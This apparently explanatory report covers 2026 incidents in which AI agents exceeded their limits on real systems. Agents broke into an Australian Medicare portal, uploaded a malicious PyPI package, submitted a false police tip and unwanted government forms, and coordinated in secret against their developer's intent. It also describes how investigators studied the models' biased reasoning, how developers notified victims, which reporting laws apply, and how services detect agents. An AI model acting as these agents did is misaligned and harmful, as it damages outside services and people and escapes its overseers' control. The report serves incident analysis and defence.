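By then OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity much more broadly. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the material under review came to roughly 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. That figure measures stored data, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's count of transcripts.

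OpenAI's review of its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian's reporting. At that rate, a year-long review would cost more than $180 million.

The review was still uncovering incidents months after they happened. On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that its agents had entered a New South Wales government website in June and accessed unpublished historical bushfire data. The Guardian attributed the delay to the volume of data.

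| Incident | When the agent acted | When investigators found it | What led them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Transcript search |
| Anthropic's research model | Probably June 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Transcript search |
| Agents in AISI's test | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Unusual outgoing traffic |
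| OpenAI's agents in New South Wales | June 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Review of 50 petabytes |

### Rerunning an incident to find its cause

Since a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of its motives, investigators can test a suspected cause by resampling. They cut the transcript just before a harmful action, change one detail, let the model continue many times and count how often it still takes the action. In the permit case, they might add a line to the office's page stating that every submission is a legal declaration. If the agent then rarely submitted the form, it had probably misunderstood what submitting meant. If it submitted the form as often as before, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation.

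Anthropic's account of its incidents changed because of experiments like this. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the prompts had misled the models into believing, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulated. If this fully explained the incidents, the models should have stopped when they saw signs that a system was real.

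Evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Anthropic resampled the model's output from the point at which it was about to commit to uploading its malicious package. Adding such evidence raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence.

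Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the history of the run. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, in only about 1% of cases had the model clearly stated that a response came from a real system. The model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently once it was pursuing a plan.

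Still, Mythos 5's beliefs about whether the host was real did affect its behavior. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued the upload by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. It seems to have needed near certainty that a system was real before it would leave it alone. A model should instead need near certainty that a system is simulated before it attacks it.

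Opus 4.7 had a different problem, since it knew that its target was a real company. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask whether the model had permission to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. Asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. Resampling shows how much this mattered:

| Change to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to alter data, bypass a login or scan |
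|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| Record showing a years-old real business | 50% | 17% |
| Notice from the site that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| Message to the model that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Service operators could post a similar notice themselves. The notice didn't stop the model from reading, but it nearly eliminated the more aggressive actions. This result comes from one model in one transcript, and Mythos 5 might well have dismissed the notice as part of the simulation.

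The research model had looked best in July because it stopped without prompting once it recognised a real company. Anthropic reran it from that point, allowing up to ten actions in each rerun, and it backed off in only 5.5% of them. It might have stopped later in the others if given more actions, but the original run was a poor guide to what the model usually does.

A small change to the instructions had a much larger effect. Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and gave it a command for doing so. The model then gave up within four turns in every rerun from the point where its target disappeared. The January incident fits this pattern, because that model had tried to quit and could not. Anthropic has not investigated the January case in the same depth, so a working exit command is a likely but unproven remedy there.

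Reminders lost their effect quickly. A message restating which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A developer that wants an agent to respect a boundary through thousands of actions may therefore need to repeat the reminder or enforce the boundary by means other than instructions.

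### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In September, Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness is a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. The company acknowledged that in July it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

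Anthropic thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and The Next Web calls them a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures. The number of cases from one testing partner supports that view. But AISI's incident happened elsewhere, over an internet connection that AISI had deliberately opened, and Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations there too, so faulty isolation explains how a model got out but much less of what it did next.

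The remedy depends on the explanation. Cutting off internet access during tests protects outsiders, but a customer's agent needs the internet to do its job. Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If Claude's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence does carry over to ordinary use, only better training or a monitor would address it.

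Anthropic looked for the origin of the bias in its training and found no single root cause, but it did find one decision it regrets. Some of its training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model only for accepting this and stopping. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them because it worried that the tasks made the model lazy and because employees found that version much more usable.

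The company later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged 2.8 in simulated scenarios, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The experiment provides stronger evidence about training than resampling can, because it changed the training itself.

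Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages, because the methods behind all these results are imperfect. In a resampled run, the model may only be continuing the bad behaviour already in its transcript, and another Claude model has to invent the outside systems' replies. Models also graded most of the outcomes, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade.

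Asking the model about an incident can be unreliable because its answers can depend on how the question is framed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave some hints that Mythos 5 doubted its own claims about a simulation, but Anthropic treats these hints as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

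### What outside investigators could see

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models and had a stake in the result. According to the news site The Decoder, METR says that independent investigators of root causes should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have parts of the training data removed to see what changes, much as Anthropic varied its training tasks.

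METR's first investigation of the summer's incidents, at OpenAI, was narrower. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so their work largely left out the missed warnings of May and June.

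Redwood Research states that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and that the investigators took no payment. They had noted in an earlier version of their report that their data was incomplete, and METR (2026) credits OpenAI with inviting them back and providing a fuller set. They established that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Someone reading a single transcript could easily have missed how many agents were involved.

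Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In July, Anthropic had also discussed letting METR run the relevant models, which METR would need to do to repeat the resampling experiments. Anthropic found the January incident while preparing the transcripts for METR, before METR began its work.

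METR's reviews do not always involve this much access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different Anthropic document for METR, using only the document itself. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed its publication, but it did neither.

Outsiders without an agreement can examine one case themselves, because Anthropic published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. In July, Anthropic said it could not yet release the other transcripts because it wanted to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

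## How developers notify affected services and report to authorities

A developer may find in an old transcript that its agent filed an unwanted permit application with a city. The application stays in the city's database until the permit office cancels it, and the office has no reason to suspect it. The developer can tell the office, report the incident to an authority, or publish an account of it. These reach different recipients, who can do different things, though people often call all three "disclosure". In 2026, developers sometimes took one of these steps weeks before another.

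### Who learns what, and what they can do

The developer usually decides whether to notify the affected service, because often nobody else knows about the incident. A useful notice to the permit office would include the time of the request, the network address it came from and the values the agent entered, so that a clerk could tell the agent's application from genuine ones. The office could then cancel it and check whether anyone had acted on it. If the agent got in through a security flaw, the service also needs a description of the flaw so it can fix it.

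A developer's notice can be useful even after the affected service has fixed the main problem. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic later gave PyPI's staff technical indicators of the incident, which can help trace what a package did.

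Developers have to report an incident to an authority only where a law requires it, and that law also sets what the report must contain. An authority can question the developer, compare incidents at several companies and warn other services. It generally can't cancel an application in a city's database, and if it keeps the report confidential, the city's permit office won't learn anything from it.

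Publishing details of an incident reaches people the developer couldn't have identified. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own transcripts. A private notice to Hugging Face would not have prompted that search. But a description precise enough for a service to recognise itself may also show an attacker how to get in. Anthropic therefore left out the organisations' names in its October report on milder cases, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have.

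News reports can name an affected service even when the developer doesn't. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies the site as the US State Department's and reports that Claude sent 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after practice environments failed to load. The story ran in Auton AI News, a minor outlet, so its details are less certain than Anthropic's own account.

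### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about a real murder to a police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. The model filled out the site's form, saying it might know something about one of the listed murders.

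Submitting a tip is the obvious example task for a page that collects tips. The instructions banned "destructive" submissions but not forms in general, so the model had to judge whether a false tip was destructive. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its October report to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence doesn't explain the false tip well, because submitting the form was a way to complete the task.

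The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then searched the website's records and found the submission, which the site had marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam check had therefore prevented the harm, even though nobody at the site knew that the sender was an AI agent. Anthropic published its report on 9 October, which gave the department two days to check its records before reporters called.

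The department responded that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," it said in a statement quoted by Fortune. The Business Times reported in October 2026 that the police also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

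The 81-day delay includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to pass the finding on. Better monitoring or searching shortens the first, while the second depends on the company's procedures for deciding whom to tell and when. If the site had forwarded the tip, detectives could have followed a false lead for all 81 days.

### Three days at Anthropic, after three months

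Anthropic identified the July break-ins on Friday 24 July and notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, its testing partner, on Monday 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic took roughly three months to detect it and another three days, including a weekend, to notify the company concerned. Sending the notices on the Friday would have shortened the total delay only slightly.

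Anthropic still hadn't reached one of the three organisations when it published its account on 30 July. The account named none of them, so an organisation that had missed Anthropic's notice would have struggled to tell that it was affected. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) stated that the company had notified all affected parties, including the organisation in the January incident.

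In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully answered a question about its internal protocols for notifying affected parties and the government (Casar, 2026). He also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three July incidents were the only ones. A week later, the company published the January case. Without a public protocol, outsiders can judge Anthropic only by its record, and its good result of three days in July does not commit it to doing the same again.

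### OpenAI's rolling notices

Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and said publicly that it suspected an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face locked out the last agents on 13 July, and OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after other agents had gained access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. Hugging Face did not learn that OpenAI was responsible until the week beginning 20 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The delay in notifying Hugging Face was therefore mostly a delay in detection, since OpenAI told Hugging Face within days of finding out.

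Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, but it was less clear whether OpenAI had told the authorities. The National (2026) asked the FBI in July whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment.

OpenAI then began reviewing its agents' past activity and sending notices as it found cases. It had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its systems. If OpenAI can't tell, for example, whether data was meant to be public, it errs on the side of notifying. A notice therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system.

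OpenAI sorts the cases into five groups:

- getting around access controls
- using passwords or keys that someone had left exposed
- injecting queries or commands, which means entering text that a server then runs as an instruction
- reaching the internal workings of a running program
- "agent spam", OpenAI's name for posts that agents leave on other people's websites

Some of the affected sites belong to governments and universities. OpenAI says this is partly because its research agents tend to look for authoritative public sources.

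OpenAI started with the more serious cases. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes these as cases in which its models may have bypassed security or impaired a service, and those in which misaligned behaviour had a negative effect on someone's website. An unwanted permit application might not qualify, because the agent would have used a public form as the site intended, without bypassing anything or slowing the site down. It might still qualify if OpenAI counted the false record left with the permit office as a negative effect, as it does with spam that someone has to clean up. By contrast, Anthropic's October report has a category for sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted.

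The review also found that agents had posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites in 53 known instances, as links that were not publicly listed. Notifying the hosting companies was enough to start fixing the problem, and by 25 September they had helped OpenAI remove most of the images. But a notice to a hosting company does not inform the people who provided the images, who were also affected.

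### The Medicare portal and other Australian sites

Emails that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November are the most detailed public record of a notice and how it was received. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of these emails.

An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending as part of a task. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

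OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, at least 29 days after finding the breach. Before the discovery, OpenAI had gone up to 54 days without detecting it. OpenAI may have spent some of the 29 days checking, since Zahn describes three rounds of automated review that narrow down the results before human investigators examine each case.

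In the email, OpenAI explained that its model had used the public reporting interface, without an account or password, to run commands on the server. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

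But OpenAI sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia found it almost 36 hours later in a "daily sweep" of the inbox. The agency began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day with help from its penetration testers, who test systems by attacking them. The Prime Minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity and AI safety bodies did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

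Services Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI could have shortened the delay by also phoning the agency or contacting the National Office of Cyber Security, rather than relying on a single inbox. A small service, such as a permit office, may have no security inbox, so a developer may need a national cybersecurity agency to pass the message on.

The Medicare portal was one of four Australian sites that OpenAI listed in its account of 28 September. The others belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI's review found the activity in mid-August, and the company notified the four bodies between 10 and 24 September. It acknowledged that its models had used the sites in unauthorised ways, but reported no access to individual patient, medical or crime records. TechSpot's *OpenAI's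 rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that confirmed unauthorised access was limited to the Medicare portal and that the activity at several other sites involved only public information.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The company also offered Australia credits from a $1 billion fund and set up a taskforce to make recommendations by the end of the year.

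| Incident | Agent acted | Developer found it | Developer told the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Until 13 July | After an alarm on 19 July | Week of 20 July |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Probably April | 24 July | Notice sent 27 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Between 18 July and 7 October | 7 October |

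Developers took longer to detect the incidents than to notify the affected services, except perhaps in the Philadelphia case. The Medicare case still stands out because OpenAI knew for about a month that an agent had found a way to run commands on a government server, but the server's owner didn't know. Anyone else who discovered the flaw during that month could have used it.

### What the law requires

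Several laws require companies to report incidents, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for catastrophes or leaks of personal data. The table lists the main duties as of early December 2026.

| Law or code | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
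| EU code of practice | A serious incident, with serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The same |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, an authority such as the police |
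| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An incident defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | The data protection authority, and the people concerned if the risk to them is high |

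The AI Act's duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), and the theft of model weights if someone is hurt as a result. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have caused death or injury. The definition also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.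 OpenAI's agents, which coordinated through an unauthorised message board before the Hugging Face attack, come closest to meeting this test, but someone would have to establish both the deception and the greater risk. The false tip and the Medicare breach almost certainly don't qualify.

SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A small model like Claude Haiku 4.5 probably falls below that threshold, and some much more capable models may too.

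#### Does anyone have to tell the permit office?

None of the AI laws in the table requires the developer to notify the affected service. Under the EU code, the developer's report should describe the victims, but it goes to the AI Office. If the Medicare breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code and OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August, OpenAI's initial report would have been due to the AI Office by 17 August, more than three weeks before Services Australia received an email.

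Data protection law comes closer, but it puts the duty to report on someone other than the developer. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, called the controller, must report a breach. When an agent breaks into a company's customer database, the controller is that company. It may not know about the breach, as with the business whose users' private chats Opus 4.7 read. The 72-hour deadline for reporting runs only from when the company becomes aware of the breach, so in practice a notice from the developer can start that period.

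The GDPR requires a processor, a firm that handles data on a controller's behalf, to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. This rule doesn't cover an agent that broke in, because the agent wasn't handling the data on the affected company's behalf, though the rule would suit such incidents. The developer also has reporting duties when the breach involves data for which it is the controller, which may include some of the 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted. None of these duties would apply to a permit application that contained no real person's details.

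#### Incidents during internal testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A developer could argue that the exemption covers an unreleased model that escapes from a sandbox, since nobody intended to test it in the real world. But under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model's life cycle starts with its main training run, and signatories to the code are expected to manage risks throughout that cycle. A company that has signed the code would therefore be in a weak position if it relied on the exemption. The exemption does not cover Claude Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic released that model in 2025, before testing it on live websites.

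California's law is clearer, because a report to the Office of Emergency Services must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Internal incidents therefore evidently count if they are severe enough. Deception of the developer can also trigger a report, except in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception would probably not cover every incident in a hacking exercise, which is designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office, so service operators can report them too.

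#### The White House accord

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had deadlines under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. An auditor could check whether a company promptly notifies affected services, but those deadlines don't require the company to do so.

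According to Cross, a White House task force created in October demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised agent behaviour and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional". The demand is not a statute, but companies have strong reasons to comply. Anthropic had briefed the White House on its October cases and notified each agency involved.

### Early notice or checked facts

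A developer that finds a suspicious transcript has to choose between telling the affected service immediately and investigating further first. The main reason to tell it immediately is that the harm may be continuing. Until the service knows, a flaw stays open, a stolen password keeps working, and a clerk may act on a false application. Services also delete old logs, often after weeks or a few months, so a delay may lose them the records they need to check what the developer tells them.

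Early notice also helps a service that has already detected a problem. Hugging Face had to treat its intruder as an unknown attacker and went to law enforcement before it learned that the agents came from a test at another AI company. Investigators who know the source know whom to ask for the agents' transcripts, and may learn that the attacker wanted answers to a test rather than money.

On the other hand, a mistaken notice can waste investigators' time. Services Australia took five days to confirm a correct report, with analysts working overnight, and another agency could spend as long on a wrong one. Developers can also misread what their agents did, as when Anthropic at first overcounted the systems its research model had broken into. Understating an incident would be worse, because a service wrongly told that an agent had seen no personal data might decide not to warn the people affected.

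Speed can also make a search less thorough, which is partly why Anthropic's July search missed the January incident. This is a reason to keep searching after sending the first notices, as Anthropic did, rather than delay them. Waiting until it found the fourth affected organisation would not have helped the three it had already found.

Most of these errors do more damage in a public account than in a private notice. A service can compare a notice with its own logs and ask questions, and the developer can send it a correction. Readers of a news story can't check it this way and may never see a correction. OpenAI (2026) still went public about the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, while its review was under way, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so there was little left to keep confidential. OpenAI added an update on 29 July and published a full technical report on 26 August.

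In the Medicare case, early publication carried more risk. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Security researchers commonly handle this situation by telling the owner of a flawed system privately, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing. This protects the service as long as the private notice is prompt.

Reporting rules already allow for incomplete information. The GDPR lets a company supply details in phases when it doesn't have them all within 72 hours. The EU code calls for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A developer could also notify services in stages. On 12 August, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia the name of the server, the time of the break-in and a warning that its investigation was continuing.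 The agency could then have started its own checks four weeks earlier.

An unwanted permit application needs even less investigation. The developer has the values the agent entered and the office has the record, so a clerk could compare them and confirm the notice in a few minutes.

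## How a service recognises a request from an AI agent

A developer's notice reaches the permit office after the application is already in its database, so the office has to recognise an agent's form on arrival to treat it differently. How much it must know depends on the remedy. It can hold the form for a clerk if it knows only that a program filled it in, but to complain to the right developer it also needs to know whose agent it was, and ideally which run submitted the form.

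Some defences work without recognising agents, as the spam check on the Philadelphia police website did. But a measure that applies to every visitor also burdens people, so an office that wants to slow down only agents has to identify them.

Agents are still a small part of the traffic most services receive. Fortune (2026), citing the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security, reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year. That growth started from very little, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which covers the same firm's data, reports that agents were still a tiny percentage of total traffic in 2025. A detector therefore has to find a few agents among many people and simpler bots.

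### Names and addresses

The simplest clue is the User-Agent header, where a client names itself. The program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, for example, calls itself "ChatGPT-User". The sender chooses this text, so any program can claim to be Chrome or Google's crawler (Srinivasan, 2026, *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*). A misleading name can also be innocent. Some agents run on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and identify themselves as Chromium so that pages display properly (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*).

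Many sites still act on the name sent with a request. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, changing only the name. They compared each response with ordinary Chrome requests made within a minute or two, to allow for pages that change on their own. About 21% of sites refused "ChatGPT-User" and another 5% sent it a different page. Only 5.7% refused an unknown bot, and 0.5% refused Firefox.

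Most of the refusals disappeared when the same client identified itself as a browser. Blocking by name therefore works only on agents that give their real names, and it gives developers a reason to hide those names.

A service can check the name against the network address the request came from. Some companies publish the ranges of addresses their agents use, so the permit office could accept "ChatGPT-User" as genuine only if the request came from OpenAI's range. An address is much harder to fake than a name, because the server sends its reply there. Chen and colleagues also had a genuine Claude fetcher request 326 pages from Anthropic's published range. It received 77% of the pages that their imitation had been denied under the same name, so many sites or their gateways evidently check more than the name.

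Few agents make this check possible. Only 7 of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* publish both a stable name and their address ranges. Meunier and Major explain that dedicated addresses are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from earlier use. If a company rents cloud servers instead, its agent's requests come from the cloud provider's addresses, which do little to identify the company.

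### Fingerprints

A service can also look at an agent's fingerprint, which is a combination of traits that the agent doesn't choose to reveal. Some of these traits are visible in the first request, such as the order of the headers and the encryption methods the client offers when it sets up a secure connection. Others require a script on the page, which can collect the browser's screen size, fonts and time zone, or record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

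*FP-Agent* tested seven agents on a purpose-built website, where they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Every agent's pointer jumped from one button to the next instead of moving across the page as a person's does. The agents that typed pressed each key within about a hundredth of a second of the previous one. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, which is not the Mac shortcut.

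The study ran each agent 1,000 times and recruited 56 students, who used their own computers. It trained a classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. In a similar experiment, *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers, with 30 sessions for each. Both studies report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. Here the classifier had to identify the particular agent as well as distinguish agents from people.

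| Evidence available to the classifier | *FP-Agent* | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested separately |
| Secure-connection settings | Not tested | 0.74 |
| Request headers | Not tested separately | 0.79 |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 0.85 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| All of the study's evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All of it, on a task not used in training | 0.93 to 0.97 | Not tested |
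| All of it, after only three requests | Not tested | Just over 0.60 |

The perfect scores apply only to agents and tasks that were in the classifier's training data. *FP-Agent* also tested a classifier on flight bookings after training it only on shopping and forum posts, and it scored 0.63 using behaviour alone. A city's permit form would differ from all three tasks. The classifier also can't identify an agent that was missing from its training data, although it might still detect that the visitor doesn't behave like a person.

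Speed is also a problem. *FP-Agent*'s combined score took about a minute of activity to level off, but an agent can fill in and submit a short permit form in a few seconds, before the script has recorded much.

The studies are too small to show how often a detector would mistake a person for an agent. Kang and colleagues' full classifier identified all 30 people correctly, but a detector that wrongly flags 9.5% of people would classify 30 people correctly about one time in 20. The people in the study also used the researchers' laptop, so their technical traits were more alike than those of 30 people using their own computers would be.

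Suppose 20 of the permit office's next 1,000 visitors are agents, and its detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag about 10 people, a third of all flagged visitors. If it wrongly flagged 9.5% of people, it would flag about 93 along with the 20 agents. An office could perhaps use such a detector to ask flagged visitors for confirmation, but not to refuse their applications.

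*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the permit case. Between January and May 2026, the researchers had six agents try to submit a three-field form on sites with different common defences, such as CAPTCHAs (tests meant to tell people from programs) and Cloudflare's free tools. Some agents got past every defence. But the researchers could distinguish all six from people, and from one another, using only the technical traits of a single request, which would be fast enough for a permit form. The traits of "people" came from the researchers' own machines, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this method would mistake members of the public for agents.

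Fayolle and colleagues also found that tools meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect, probably because a site can detect invented details that don't fit the rest of the fingerprint. *FP-Agent* found, for example, that Skyvern, an open-source agent, reported the same New York time zone and screen size on different computers.

This advantage may not last, because developers can change how their agents behave. In *FP-Agent*, Claude normally filled in text fields programmatically, but it switched to individual keystrokes when prompted to type. Kang and colleagues expect that imitating a person convincingly would take considerable resources, but they did not test their classifier against an agent trying to evade it.

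### How a request signature works

A sender can prove who it is by signing its requests, so the service doesn't have to guess from fingerprints. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny), the standard known as RFC 9421, defines a general method for signing chosen parts of a web message. Meunier (2025) announced drafts in May 2025 that apply this method to bots, and the work is now called Web Bot Auth. The September 2026 version, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, is still a draft and may change.

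The agent's company first creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key, which can produce signatures, and publishes the public key, which can only check them. By default, the company puts the public key in a directory at a fixed location on its website, so a service can find it without a prior arrangement.

When the agent is about to submit the permit form, the software that sends its requests assembles a short text from parts of the request. Adapted from an example in the draft, with long values shortened, the text might be:

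```
"@method": POST
"@authority": permits.example
"@path": /street-closure
"content-digest": sha-256=:CADMT2…:
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
  ;created=1796472000;expires=1796472060
  ;keyid="poqkLG…";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The first three lines identify the action, the website and the page. The digest is a short code computed from the form's contents, which changes if anyone alters them. The next line gives the website where the company publishes its key. The last entry lists the signed parts, the key's identifier and two times in seconds since 1970, here noon on 5 December 2026 and one minute later. (The real text keeps this entry on one line.)

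The software signs the text with the private key. It then sends the form with three extra headers containing the signature, the list of signed parts with their times, and the location of the matching public key.

The permit office, or the gateway in front of it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later requests. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against that text. If someone had changed the page's path on the way, the rebuilt text would differ and the check would fail. The office also has to compute the digest of the form it received to make sure the contents match.

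If the company's directory is down, the office can't check the signature, though it may still be genuine. Meunier and Major recommend treating such a request as unverified and judging it by other means, as the office would have done before signatures existed.

### Limiting replay

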